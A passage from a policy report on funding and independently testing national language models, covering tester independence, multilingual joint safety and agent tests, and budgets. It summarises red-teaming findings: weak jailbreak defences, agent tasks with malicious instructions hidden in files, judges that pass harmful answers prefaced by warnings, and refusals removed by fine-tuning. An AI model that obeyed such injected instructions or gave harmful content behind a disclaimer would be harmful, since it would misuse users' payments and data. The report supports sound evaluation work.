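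Small improvements are hard to confirm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent, a tester would need about 430 different prompts before the repair and another 430 after. Funders who cannot afford that many should look for large improvements and treat small ones as unproven.

The tester also has to keep a record that others can check. UK AISI's Inspect platform saves a log of every run by default, and the Indian software's logs contain each prompt, answer and score. An auditor can use these logs to rescore a sample and run the test again. The record should identify the exact version of the model, including any compression. The Indian pilot used compressed copies that fit on a single processor, so a ministry that runs the full-sized model cannot assume it will answer the same way.

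Finally, the funder should set a date for checking whether the developer acted on the results. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest six months or a year after the exercise. That is reasonable for a service already in use, but the developer of an open-weight model has to fix the problems and retest the model before anyone can download it.

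## Who should do the testing

A developer could run all the tests itself and publish the scores, as Gnani.ai did with Evon. A funder that wants outside testers can turn to a national safety institute, a university or civil society group, or a foreign or regional institute.

To be independent, a tester must not have built the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also requires that it can judge and publish its results without pressure from whoever supplies the computing power. The tester must be able to run and repeat the tests, and it must stay in operation long enough to test later versions.

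| Tester | Independence | Access before release | Language skill | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Full | Good in the languages it trained the model on | None over others |
| National safety institute | Separate from the developer, but often under the ministry that funds it | Needs the developer's consent or a contract clause | Depends on its partners | Usually none |
| University or civil society group | Good, unless it builds models or relies on a company's free computing | Needs consent or a clause | Often the best | None |
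| Foreign or regional institute | Separate from the funder, but may serve its own government's interests | Needs consent or a clause, and may raise security objections | Weak without local staff | None outside its own territory |

The developer should test every model, even if others test it too, because it has the weights long before anyone else and is the only possible tester that can also fix a fault. An outside tester can then repeat a sample of the developer's tests and spend the rest of the time on what the developer left out.

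National institutes vary in their powers. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, contrast the EU AI Office, which has legal powers under the AI Act, with the British institute, which has no regulatory powers but had tested five models by mid-2024. India's institute, like the British one, depends on consent or a clause in the grant agreement. A country without an institute can give the role to an existing body, as Singapore did with a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

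### What African projects show about independence

Universities and civil society groups often have the best language skills, but they may depend on the companies they test. Masakhane, an African research community, made a test called Uhura by translating two English question sets into six African languages. It ran the test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. Masakhane published the results independently, but OpenAI could have ended the access at any time, and a team that needs credits for its next project has a reason to soften its criticism.

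Uhura is one of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that Adan and colleagues examined. They rated only two as highly independent. One, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time. The other, by a team at South African universities, labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages with volunteers, university computers and some paid cloud services. Sunbird worked on speech recognition and the South African team on detecting sentiment, so neither project tested chatbot safety. But both show that a local group can design, run and publish an evaluation with modest resources.

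A national model should be easier to test than OpenAI's if its weights are open, because a university can run it on its own machines and nobody can cut off access. Getting access before release is harder. None of the five African projects that measured models' abilities documents such access, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release. A university can test a state-backed model in time only if the funder requires the developer to hand over a copy.

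A foreign institute is the tester least likely to worry about embarrassing the local minister. But a government that paid for a model so that it would depend less on foreigners may not want to send the unreleased weights to another government's agency. It could instead keep the weights on a domestic server and let the foreign team send prompts. The team could then check whether a pensions helpline misstates the rules, but it would need the weights themselves to find out how easily someone could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

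For a research release, the developer's own tests should be enough if a university group repeats a sample of them. A general public release needs an outside team, usually a university or civil society group, because most of the work is writing and scoring prompts in local languages. For a public service, the ministry that runs it should appoint the tester, rather than the developer. Few local groups have experience with dangerous-capability tests, so a foreign institute may be the only realistic choice for those, with local speakers helping to test tasks such as phone fraud.

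### When one ministry funds, uses and judges a model

The IndiaAI Mission, the IndiaAI Safety Institute and UIDAI all come under India's electronics ministry. One minister could therefore be responsible for a model's funding, the service that relies on it and the body that tests it.

An official can bias a test without falsifying any results. They can leave out Odia because reviewers are hard to find, accept the developer's choice of attacks, or schedule the report for the month after the launch. The official can defend each decision on its own and may not notice that they all favour the model.

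One remedy is for the head of the testing body to report to a different ministry or to parliament, and for the funding ministry to have no say in that person's appointment or budget. This protects the tester from the most direct pressure, though the whole government may still want the launch to go well. In a small country, other ministries may not have anyone who understands the work.

An outside panel is easier to set up. Three to five people could approve the test plan before the tester runs it, then read the logs as well as the summary. At least one should speak the languages of the service, and all should declare their ties to developers. Conflicts of interest would rule out more people than one might expect. For example, IIT Bombay leads BharatGen, so its staff should not sit on a panel that judges BharatGen's models. The panel also has to see the results at the same time as the ministry,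 so that the ministry can't choose what to show it.

Publishing the report costs less than either and is probably more effective. The agreement with the tester should fix a publication date before anyone knows the results. The ministry could have two weeks to point out factual errors and security problems, but no power to block the report. Some details have to stay private. The Canadian institute has argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous material, such as effective jailbreaks and test data on biological weapons. A ministry could abuse this exception, so the panel should decide what to leave out.

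When a model's weights are open, publication also lets others rerun the tests and challenge the official result. Nobody outside UIDAI can do this with its offline voice system. For closed services like this, a ministry should have both a panel and a published report.

The national audit office can then check how the testing was done. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, for instance, reports to Parliament and not to the electronics ministry. Auditors can find out whether the tester had ties to the developer, whether the tests covered every language in the plan, and whether the ministry accepted the results before it opened the service. They are less likely to be able to judge whether an answer in Odia is dangerous, and they usually do their work after the service has opened.

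Relying on someone else's computing power can also compromise a tester's independence. If a university tests a model on processors from the IndiaAI Mission, the mission can withdraw them when early results look bad. The mission should allocate all the processor time before the first test, including some for repeat tests.

### The measurement network

In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent in Seoul to create a network of AI safety institutes. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, the signatories wanted to develop best practices, share testing resources, exchange findings and monitor harms and incidents together. The network began in November 2024 and changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

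UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. No later change is known. Kenya is the only developing country among them. It had not signed the Seoul statement, so signing was not a condition of membership. India is not on the list, although the members planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

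The network has published three joint tests.

| Test | Models | Languages | Leaders | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in the multilingual part | United States, UK, Singapore | English well ahead of Yoruba and Swahili on exam questions |
| Chat safety and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Singapore, Japan, UK | On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's |
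| Agents, July 2025 | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Singapore, UK | On average, the models passed 46% and 23% of the fraud and data-leak tasks |

The pilot was mainly a test of methods. NIST, the American standards agency, says members ran the model on two platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to help make such tools work together. The exam questions measured knowledge, not safety.

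### What the chat test found

The second exercise is the most relevant to national language models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced it at a summit in Paris in its statement *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). According to the Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the cybersecurity part used more than 130,000 prompts. For the chat part, members started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks. They translated these into nine languages, but translated only part of the set for some of them.

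Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, report that results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent. On privacy, English did worse than some other languages. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest. For at least one model, only about half of the answers to jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. The share of unacceptable answers is not an attack success rate, because the prompts included harmless questions and an irrelevant answer could also count as unacceptable.

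The choice of model mattered at least as much as the language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category of harm. The network shared its methods, but a Kenyan ministry couldn't use these results to choose between the models, because the report calls them Model A and Model B and doesn't reveal which is which. The report also gives the size of both as 20 to 30 billion parameters, whereas the Mistral Large that the Seoul team tested has 123 billion.

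Some translated prompts made little sense in the places they were meant for. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. The model replied in barely comprehensible Telugu, then switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. This showed that the model's Telugu was poor, but revealed little about privacy risks in Telangana or Andhra Pradesh. Differences in law caused a similar problem. Canada's Cantonese reviewers judged the answers by Canadian law, under which T.S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright since 2016, so prompts about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything.

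### What the agent test found

An agent is a model that can use software tools, for instance to read files or send money. The third exercise tested two agents on 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found low pass rates in every language, 33 to 57 per cent for the stronger model and 14 to 35 per cent for the weaker one, and no consistent ranking of languages once they separated the results by model and type of risk. A 23 per cent pass rate does not mean 77 per cent harmful behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it could not work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in this kind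 of technical failure. Still, a ministry that tested its chatbot and later lets it update records or make payments would need to test it again as an agent.

Both exercises compared AI judges with human reviewers. In the chat test, the two disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, usually because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In the agent test, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 per cent, depending on the judge and the language, and was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges also classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

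Kiswahili had been one of the four languages with disagreement of 5 per cent or less in the chat test. The two exercises used different judges and tasks, so the change has several possible explanations, but a tester cannot assume that a judge that works for chat will also work for agents.

### Who did which part of the work

Kenya's part grew from one exercise to the next. In the chat test, its staff scored the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. For the agent test, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, out of about 80 fraud tasks. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

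Money does not fully explain why Kenya has no recorded model runs, because Canada has none either. Canada's work on Cantonese and Farsi was much like Kenya's on Kiswahili. The published records leave out some of what members did, and they do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Even so, an institute that has only written tasks and scored answers may be unable to repeat the test at home, as its own government will need it to do.

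Hindi and Telugu had even less representation, since India had no institute in the network. Speakers of both languages reviewed the answers, but no Indian body had a say in which frauds to test, even though hundreds of millions of people in India use the same payment system.

### From safety to measurement

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The press release presents public trust as a way to get more people to adopt AI. It doesn't mention monitoring harms and incidents, which the founders had planned in Seoul.

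The change of name should make little difference to a country seeking help, because the early exercises were already about methods. The chat report says that test results were not its main purpose, and the network never offered to certify that a model was safe. A ministry that asks the network's members for help can expect advice on how to measure a failure rate, but will have to decide for itself what rate is acceptable.

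The members' work since the network changed its name may matter more than the change itself. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint test after the one from July 2025. The network has instead published a list of agreed practices, in February 2026, and its first full guidance, in July. A country that hoped to learn by taking part in a test, as Kenya did, has had no new published exercise to learn from. The name change may not have caused this, and members may be running unannounced tests.

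The February list in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* is short enough to attach to a contract. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should report each evaluation separately, with estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider different languages and cultures. An auditor could check most of this without technical training, but a developer could follow every point and still have a dangerous model.

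The July guidance explains in more detail how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. A separate post by the French institute may be more useful to a poor country. It recommends working out which decision a test will inform, and which results would change that decision, before spending anything. A tester can then start with light tests and go deeper only if those tests find something.

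Members also have their own interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes American participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and promises to advocate for US interests. A government whose model started from a Chinese base, as Kazakhstan's reportedly did, might therefore prefer a second opinion from Singapore.

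### Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is setting up its own AI safety network. Its secretary-general looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*). On 26 October 2025, ASEAN issued a declaration to establish it (ASEAN, 2025). In January 2026, the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, 2026, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*).

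Much of the ASEAN AI Safety Network is still a plan. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists shared research and support for national safeguards among its functions, and notes that the declaration left ministers to work out how to run and fund it. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) adds training and cooperation with industry. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* also lists companies as expected partners. If those companies build models, the network will need rules to keep them out of tests of their own and their competitors' products.

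The ASEAN network is not known to have run a test. Until it publishes one, a Thai or Indonesian ministry would do better to approach Singapore's institute, which helped lead all three of the measurement network's exercises and has tested models in Malay.

In Africa, Masakhane has more finished work. Besides Uhura, it has produced AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages and has a smaller version for people who can't afford to run the full one. For IrokoBench, people translated three tests into 17 languages, with support from five separate short-term sources. Both benchmarks measure ability, not safety, but a safety tester could use them to check a model's comprehension first. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, which none of Masakhane's projects has, but there is no public record of it having its own computing resources.

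The institutions behind Latam-GPT know the region's languages and law, so Latin American governments could ask them to help with testing. Because these institutions helped to build Latam-GPT, a funder should ask institutions outside the project to test that model, or at least to choose the harmful prompts used in the tests.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The New Delhi summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) recognises the development of a Trusted AI Commons, which is to be a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use and adapt. It is voluntary and non-binding. Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the declaration. The countries include India, Kenya, Brazil, Chile, Kazakhstan, China and the United States, but not Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam or Nigeria.

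The Commons could suit India better than the measurement network, because India would not need an invitation to use it. A Nigerian university could presumably use it too, whether or not Nigeria endorsed the declaration. But the declaration includes no promise of the staff, computing or money needed to run the tests. The value of the Commons will depend on whether anyone adds prompts in languages such as Odia or Hausa.

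Civil society groups used the same summit to discuss who has the capacity to test. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* describes a forum of nearly 300 academics and civil society participants, and travel support for about four dozen experts from developing countries. It reports discussions, not tests. A ministry looking for panel members with no ties to its developers could start with those people.

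### What a network can supply

Countries outside the measurement network can use much of what it has made. Moonshot and Inspect are free, and the prompts from the chat test, including the Telugu ones, are in Moonshot's public repository. An Indian university could run these prompts on a Sarvam model without asking permission. Sarvam could also run them beforehand, however, so they would make a poor final test.

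Membership also provides training and a second opinion. Kenyan staff co-authored both multilingual reports. Australia and Japan repeated parts of the chat test on their own systems. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's scoring of the English answers in the agent test. A small institute that has to tell its minister that a model is unsafe would be in a much stronger position if another country had found the same fault.

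A country that joins should negotiate its role before the next exercise begins. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models and computing. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped make. India, for example, could lead the work on payment fraud and run the tests at an Indian university.

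The measurement network has no authority to make developers such as Sarvam or CENIA cooperate, and the EU AI Office's powers come from European law. The first two exercises used models that anyone could already download, so developers did not have to provide anything in advance. For an unreleased national model, the government that paid for it has to provide access.

Knowledge of local harms also has to come from the country. Kenya's ten fraud tasks were in the agent test because Kenyans wrote them. The network's multilingual safety tests have covered two of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and no Indian institute contributed tasks in either language.

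## What testing costs and how to share it

Safety testing requires paying native speakers to write the prompts and score the answers, and India has set aside little money for this. The electronics ministry gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology a breakdown of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore. Safe and Trusted AI, the component that includes the safety institute, gets Rs 20.46 crore, or about 0.2 per cent. Overheads and contingency get five times as much as Safe and Trusted AI, and the centre that funds the models gets 96 times as much, at Rs 1,971.37 crore.

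Safety funding averages about Rs 4.1 crore a year. Over the five years, that is about Rs 1 crore for each of the 20 supported proposals, which ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) divides into 12 large multimodal models and eight small language models. But this funding must also cover the institute and 13 research projects, so much less is available to test each model.

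The IndiaAI mission had also received only Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, under 4 per cent of its total budget, according to veda.ng, a website that reviewed the parliamentary answers. If safety got its 0.2 per cent share, it received about Rs 0.8 crore. Nobody outside the government can check this, because the ministry's answer listed allocations for each component but not spending.

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, found that over 85 per cent of more than Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidies went to developers of Indian generative models. It describes this money as disbursed, but the total is well above the cash the IndiaAI mission had received, so it presumably includes subsidies that the mission had approved but not yet paid.

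### What other institutes have

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million for 2026, or $15 million with a government loan | No figure found |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million in 2024 to set it up | More than 125 |
| Singapore's institute | About S$10 million a year | No figure found |
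| Japan's institute | No figure found | About 23 |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million pledged in 2024 | No figure found |
| Kenya's planned institute | No figure found | No figure found |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Part of about Rs 4.1 crore a year | No figure found |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute. Most of the others come from a comparison on veda.ng, which took the Singaporean and Japanese figures from other secondary accounts, so they are approximate.

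India's Rs 4.1 crore is about $450,000 a year, assuming Rs 90 to the dollar. Singapore's institute has more than 15 times as much, and Britain's has nearly 200 times as much. Staff at the British institute below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Two such salaries would use up most of India's yearly safety money. The gap will grow, since HM Treasury promises the British institute another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

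An Indian funder does not need a budget as large as the British institute's, however. The institute tests the world's strongest models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than for mistakes about pension deadlines in Odia. Skilled testers can also work quickly. The Star reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A poorer country could hire a few such people for a week, if it can find them, without founding an institute.

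Kenya already has a team that works with the measurement network, but the Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy* (2025) lists a national AI risk and safety institute as something still to develop and gives no cost or staffing for it. *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan of the Kenyan National AI*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, puts the whole strategy at KSh 152 billion ($1.19 billion), half of it for infrastructure. If Kenya set aside 0.2 per cent of that for safety, the same share as India, it would have about $2.3 million, roughly what India has allocated to safety over five years. But The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* reports that the government has not fully worked out how to finance the plan. A bill to create an AI commissioner, still a proposal when EY (2026) described it in June, would add another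 office to fund.

### A worked budget for one model

Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* reports that Sarvam got 4,096 NVIDIA H100 processors, with a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore against a computing cost of Rs 246.71 crore. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* traces the same figures to the IndiaAI website and gives the period as six months. If the processors ran continuously, they provided about 17.9 million processor-hours, so the Rs 246.71 crore cost works out to about Rs 138 per processor-hour.

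That fits the official price lists. PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists the lowest bid for an H100 of the same type at Rs 153 an hour on demand and Rs 134.10 an hour on a one-month contract. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* still listed eight of them at Rs 1,224 an hour in March 2026, or Rs 153 each. A government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house, gives an average of Rs 150 an hour for the more powerful processors. The widely advertised price of Rs 65 an hour would be misleading here because it is close to what entry-level processors cost, according to veda.ng.

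The sources disagree about how much of the bill the government pays. PIB describes the whole amount as "financial and compute support", while the two press reports count only Rs 98.68 crore as subsidy. The Standing Committee describes the support as 40 per cent grant and 60 per cent equity, which would reconcile the two accounts, because Rs 98.68 crore is 40 per cent of the bill. If a funder sets aside 1 per cent for testing, the agreement has to specify whether that means 1 per cent of the bill, about Rs 2.5 crore, or of the grant, about Rs 1 crore.

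Suppose a funder wants to test a model of this size for general public release in all 22 constitutional languages. It rents eight H100s for 200 hours and hires 15 testers in each language for ten days, at an assumed Rs 5,000 per tester per day.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8 × 200 hours × Rs 153 | Rs 244,800 |
| Testers | 15 × 22 languages × 10 days × Rs 5,000 | Rs 1.65 crore |
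| Total | | About Rs 1.67 crore |

The testers cost 67 times as much as the processors. Testing needs little processor time compared with training, and Sarvam's 4,096 processors could have supplied all of it in under 25 minutes. The testers would still cost more than six times as much as the processors if the tests took ten times as long to run, and more than 30 times as much if the testers' pay were halved.

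Ten days should be long enough if the work is well organised. Suppose the 15 testers in each language spend half their time writing and checking prompts, at 20 a day each, and half scoring answers, at 200 a day each. They would produce 1,500 prompts, or 300 in each of five categories of harm, and could score 7,500 answers twice, which covers five runs of every prompt. These rates are guesses, and a funder should test them in one language before hiring people in 22.

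The total is about 0.7 per cent of Sarvam's computing bill. If the funder had set aside 1 per cent, it would have had about Rs 0.8 crore left for a coordinator, an outside panel and a retest after repairs. The budget does not cover full dangerous-capability tests, which need specialists who cost far more than Rs 5,000 a day.

India's usual focus on processors therefore does little to help with testing. The mission may have processors to spare: veda.ng cites an Economic Times report that cloud companies had committed 33,099 of them and end users were using 7,418. A university team would welcome a free allocation of idle processors, but it would cover less than 2 per cent of the worked budget. The stress-testing grants include no computing, which is roughly the right choice for a model of this size.

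### A country with a hundredth of India's budget

A programme one-hundredth the size of India's would have a total budget of about Rs 104 crore. If its developer's computing bill were also one-hundredth of Sarvam's, 1 per cent of that bill would be about Rs 247,000. This would pay for the eight processors in the worked budget and leave less than Rs 2,000 for people.

Such a programme would probably build a smaller model, and one processor might be enough to test it. Using the processor for 200 hours would cost about Rs 31,000 and leave enough money for 43 days of testers' time at the Indian rate. Four people could work for five days in each of two languages. At the same speed as before, they could write and score about 60 prompts in three categories of harm. That is enough for the short test, which detects a bad model, but not for the full test.

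The cost of testing depends on the number of languages and the size of the sample, and neither falls when the grant is smaller. Paying testers for a full test in one language costs Rs 750,000, which is about 3 per cent of the smaller developer's computing bill. Latam-GPT cost $550,000, and 1 per cent of that is $5,500. Testing its three main languages on the same scale would cost about $28,000 even at Indian rates of pay, or 5 per cent of the project's cost. A funder should therefore set a minimum amount for each language as well as a percentage.

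A very small programme can also have the developer release the model only to named researchers. The funder can then start with the short test and pay for the full one when somebody wants to release the model to the public.

### Ways to spend less

Starting with six languages instead of 22 would save Rs 1.2 crore. The risk would fall on speakers of the other 16, mostly smaller languages with less text. A ministry can reduce this risk by offering its service only in the languages it has tested. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, because people will use the model in Santali whether or not anyone has tested it in that language.

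The short test in every language, with 60 prompts per category instead of 300, is usually a better way to save money. The testers would cost about Rs 0.33 crore for all 22 languages, and if the model failed, the funder would not have to spend the other Rs 1.3 crore on the full test.

**Shared test sets.** Testing all 20 of the mission's models separately on this scale would cost about Rs 33 crore, more than the five-year allocation for safety. If writing and checking prompts takes half of the testers' time, sharing one set of prompts would cut the total to about Rs 18 crore. Both figures would be lower in practice because some of the models are small or specialised and will not cover every language.

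Countries can share test sets too. Tamil prompts would be useful in India, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Singapore, and Swahili prompts in Kenya and Tanzania. But each country has its own identity cards, payment systems and ethnic tensions, so it would still need to write some prompts itself. Countries that share prompts will also miss the same problems. The funders could share the translated prompts and keep the locally written ones secret for the final test.

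**Reusing the base model's results.** A developer that adapts a foreign model can sometimes reuse the results of that model's dangerous-capability tests, because further training on, for example, Thai news and textbooks is unlikely to teach it much about making weapons. A small programme may have no specialists of its own to run the tests, so reusing results could save it more than any other measure.

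The funder cannot reuse the base model's refusal results in the same way, because adaptation can weaken refusals. If the original company tested the model's capabilities with its refusals in place, a low score may only show that the model refused, and an adapted version that no longer refuses could be more dangerous. The funder should therefore rely only on capability tests that measured what the base model could do without its safeguards. It should also check that the new training data contain nothing on the dangerous subjects.

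A developer that releases a new version may want to retest only the languages or subjects it worked on. But processor time is so cheap that it makes more sense to rerun every old prompt and save on human reviewers instead. Software can pick out the answers whose meaning seems to have changed, and native speakers can read those and a sample of the rest. The software may miss changes in languages it handles poorly, so the sample should be larger in those languages.

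**Open tools.** The worked budget includes nothing for software because free platforms such as Inspect already exist. They save months of programming and make tests easier for others to repeat, but they don't remove the main cost, and somebody still has to maintain the software and write new prompts.

The government could reserve a fixed share of each grant for testing. This would not make testing cheaper, but it would protect the money from later cuts. One per cent of the budget of the centre that funds the models would be Rs 19.7 crore, which would nearly double the mission's safety budget. The shares should go into a common fund that pays the testers, so that they do not depend on developers for their fees. The fund could also move testing money from a large model with few users to a small one that runs a national helpline.

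### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

Someone running a health or farming service could reasonably object to spending the worked budget's Rs 1.67 crore on testing. The same money would pay for about 109,000 hours on an H100 GPU, enough to keep 12 of them answering questions for a year, or it could pay for nurses. They could argue that richer countries can afford to test for remote risks, but that in a poor country a service that is sometimes wrong may be much better than none.

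A shortage of money has not held back India's mission. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reports that the mission had spent Rs 256.86 crore by December 2025, about 32 per cent of that year's revised budget of Rs 800 crore. In the previous year it spent only 11 per cent. Officials blamed the time it took to set up institutions, consult people and write guidelines. Testing one model would have cost a small part of the unspent money.

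That reply has limits. The finance ministry gave the mission Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27, half of what the electronics ministry had proposed, so unspent money may not be available for long. The people who can write good prompts in Santali may also be the people best able to improve a Santali service, and there are no more of them just because a budget is unspent. The reply does not apply to a country like Kenya, which is still looking for money to carry out its plan.

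A better reply is to compare the cost of testing with the losses it could prevent. A one-in-a-thousand mistake in UIDAI's voice system would affect 40,000 people. If a test costing Rs 1.67 crore led to a repair, it would pay for itself if the mistake would otherwise have cost each person about Rs 420, for example in lost wages and a trip to an enrolment centre. If the test had only an even chance of finding the fault, the break-even loss would be about Rs 840 per person, which is still far less than a stopped pension would cost.

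The same calculation supports the objection for a small service. With 5,000 users, a mistake of the same frequency would affect five people, and the test would have to save each of them more than Rs 33 lakh (Rs 3.3 million) to justify its cost, so a full test in 22 languages would waste money. A pilot like this would need testing only in its own languages and on its own tasks, with a person checking the riskiest answers. The ministry could pay for more testing before it expanded the service.

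Money spent on testing can also improve the service, because the native speakers who look for harmful answers will find confusing answers and factual errors too. Without testing, the developer would learn of these only from complaints, if at all. The funder has to leave the developer enough money to fix the problems that testing finds.

### Using a foreign model that others have tested

A government short of money could adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Sarvam's computing bill was about $27 million at the same assumed exchange rate, which is about 50 times what it cost to adapt Llama into Latam-GPT. The difference would cover the worked budget more than 100 times.

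Adapting a tested model saves much less on testing than on training. The developer may be able to reuse the capability results, but it has to test refusals, bias and local facts again in every language. Using a downloadable foreign model without further training is cheaper. The ministry can supply the relevant rules with each question, so that the model does not have to know them, and add a filter. The model's refusals then stay the same, and the test results from the company that built it still apply, at least in the languages the company tested.

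The ministry would still have to test its service and could not rely on tests done abroad. For a helpline in three languages, testers and processors on the scale of the worked budget would cost about Rs 0.25 crore. The ministry would be testing only one service, and would not also have to pay to find out what its own training had broken.

A ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own servers keeps some of the benefits of a national model, because it still controls its data and its access to the model. But it gives up influence over the training data and relies on a foreign company for better versions. The decision may depend on how well the available models handle the language of the service. If no current downloadable model is good enough, the government has to pay for further training and a full test of the result.

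## Making the duties binding before and after release

Even if a funder has arranged and budgeted for testing, it can stop a bad release only if its agreement with the developer gives it that power. Even then, the threat of losing a grant matters less to a developer with plenty of other money. For example, CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reports a June 2026 funding round more than eight times the size of Sarvam's computing bill.

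The table gives sample wording for duties at five stages, which a funder or ministry could adapt. The 72-hour deadline for incidents comes from Vietnam's rules.

| Stage | Sample duty | Proof to demand | Remedy for breach | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | "We will test the model for these harms in these languages, with this tester, at this cost." | A costed plan with the tester's written quotation | The funder rejects the proposal | The developer promises tests, then moves the money to training |
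| Each payment | "We will send test results for the newest version before we receive more support." | Results for each language and harm, with full logs | The funder holds back the next payment or block of processor time | The developer tests an earlier version or reports only an average |
| Release gate | "We will not let the weights leave the project until the outside panel accepts the results in writing." | The panel's signed decision, which identifies the exact files | The funder recovers part of the support and bars the developer from the next call | The developer calls the release a preview, or a partner publishes the weights |
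| Public-service contract | "We will open the service only after the ministry's tester has passed the complete application." | A test report on every task in every language | The ministry refuses to accept or pay for the service | The supplier submits results for the bare model, or calls the launch a pilot |
| Operation | "We will report serious incidents within 72 hours and retest before we change the model." | An incident log, and a monthly sample of conversations scored by native speakers | The ministry goes back to the tested version, suspends the service or ends the contract | The supplier blames users for failures, or changes the model and keeps its name |

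### Before and during training

India's call for proposals asked applicants how they would evaluate their models over time, but not what the tests would cost. A testing plan with costs lets the funder compare applicants and spot those who have not thought about testing. The funder should copy the plan into the signed agreement and keep the testing money in a separate budget line, so that the developer cannot spend it on more training.

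Withholding a payment works only if the developer is the one receiving it. Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reports that India's computing subsidy goes to cloud companies instead. The IndiaAI Mission would therefore have to withhold processor time, and its contracts with the cloud companies would have to let it pause an allocation. It could still do this with Sarvam's next model. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the electronics ministry, said in November that the mission was still supporting the company's work on a trillion-parameter model, according to WebIndia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026).

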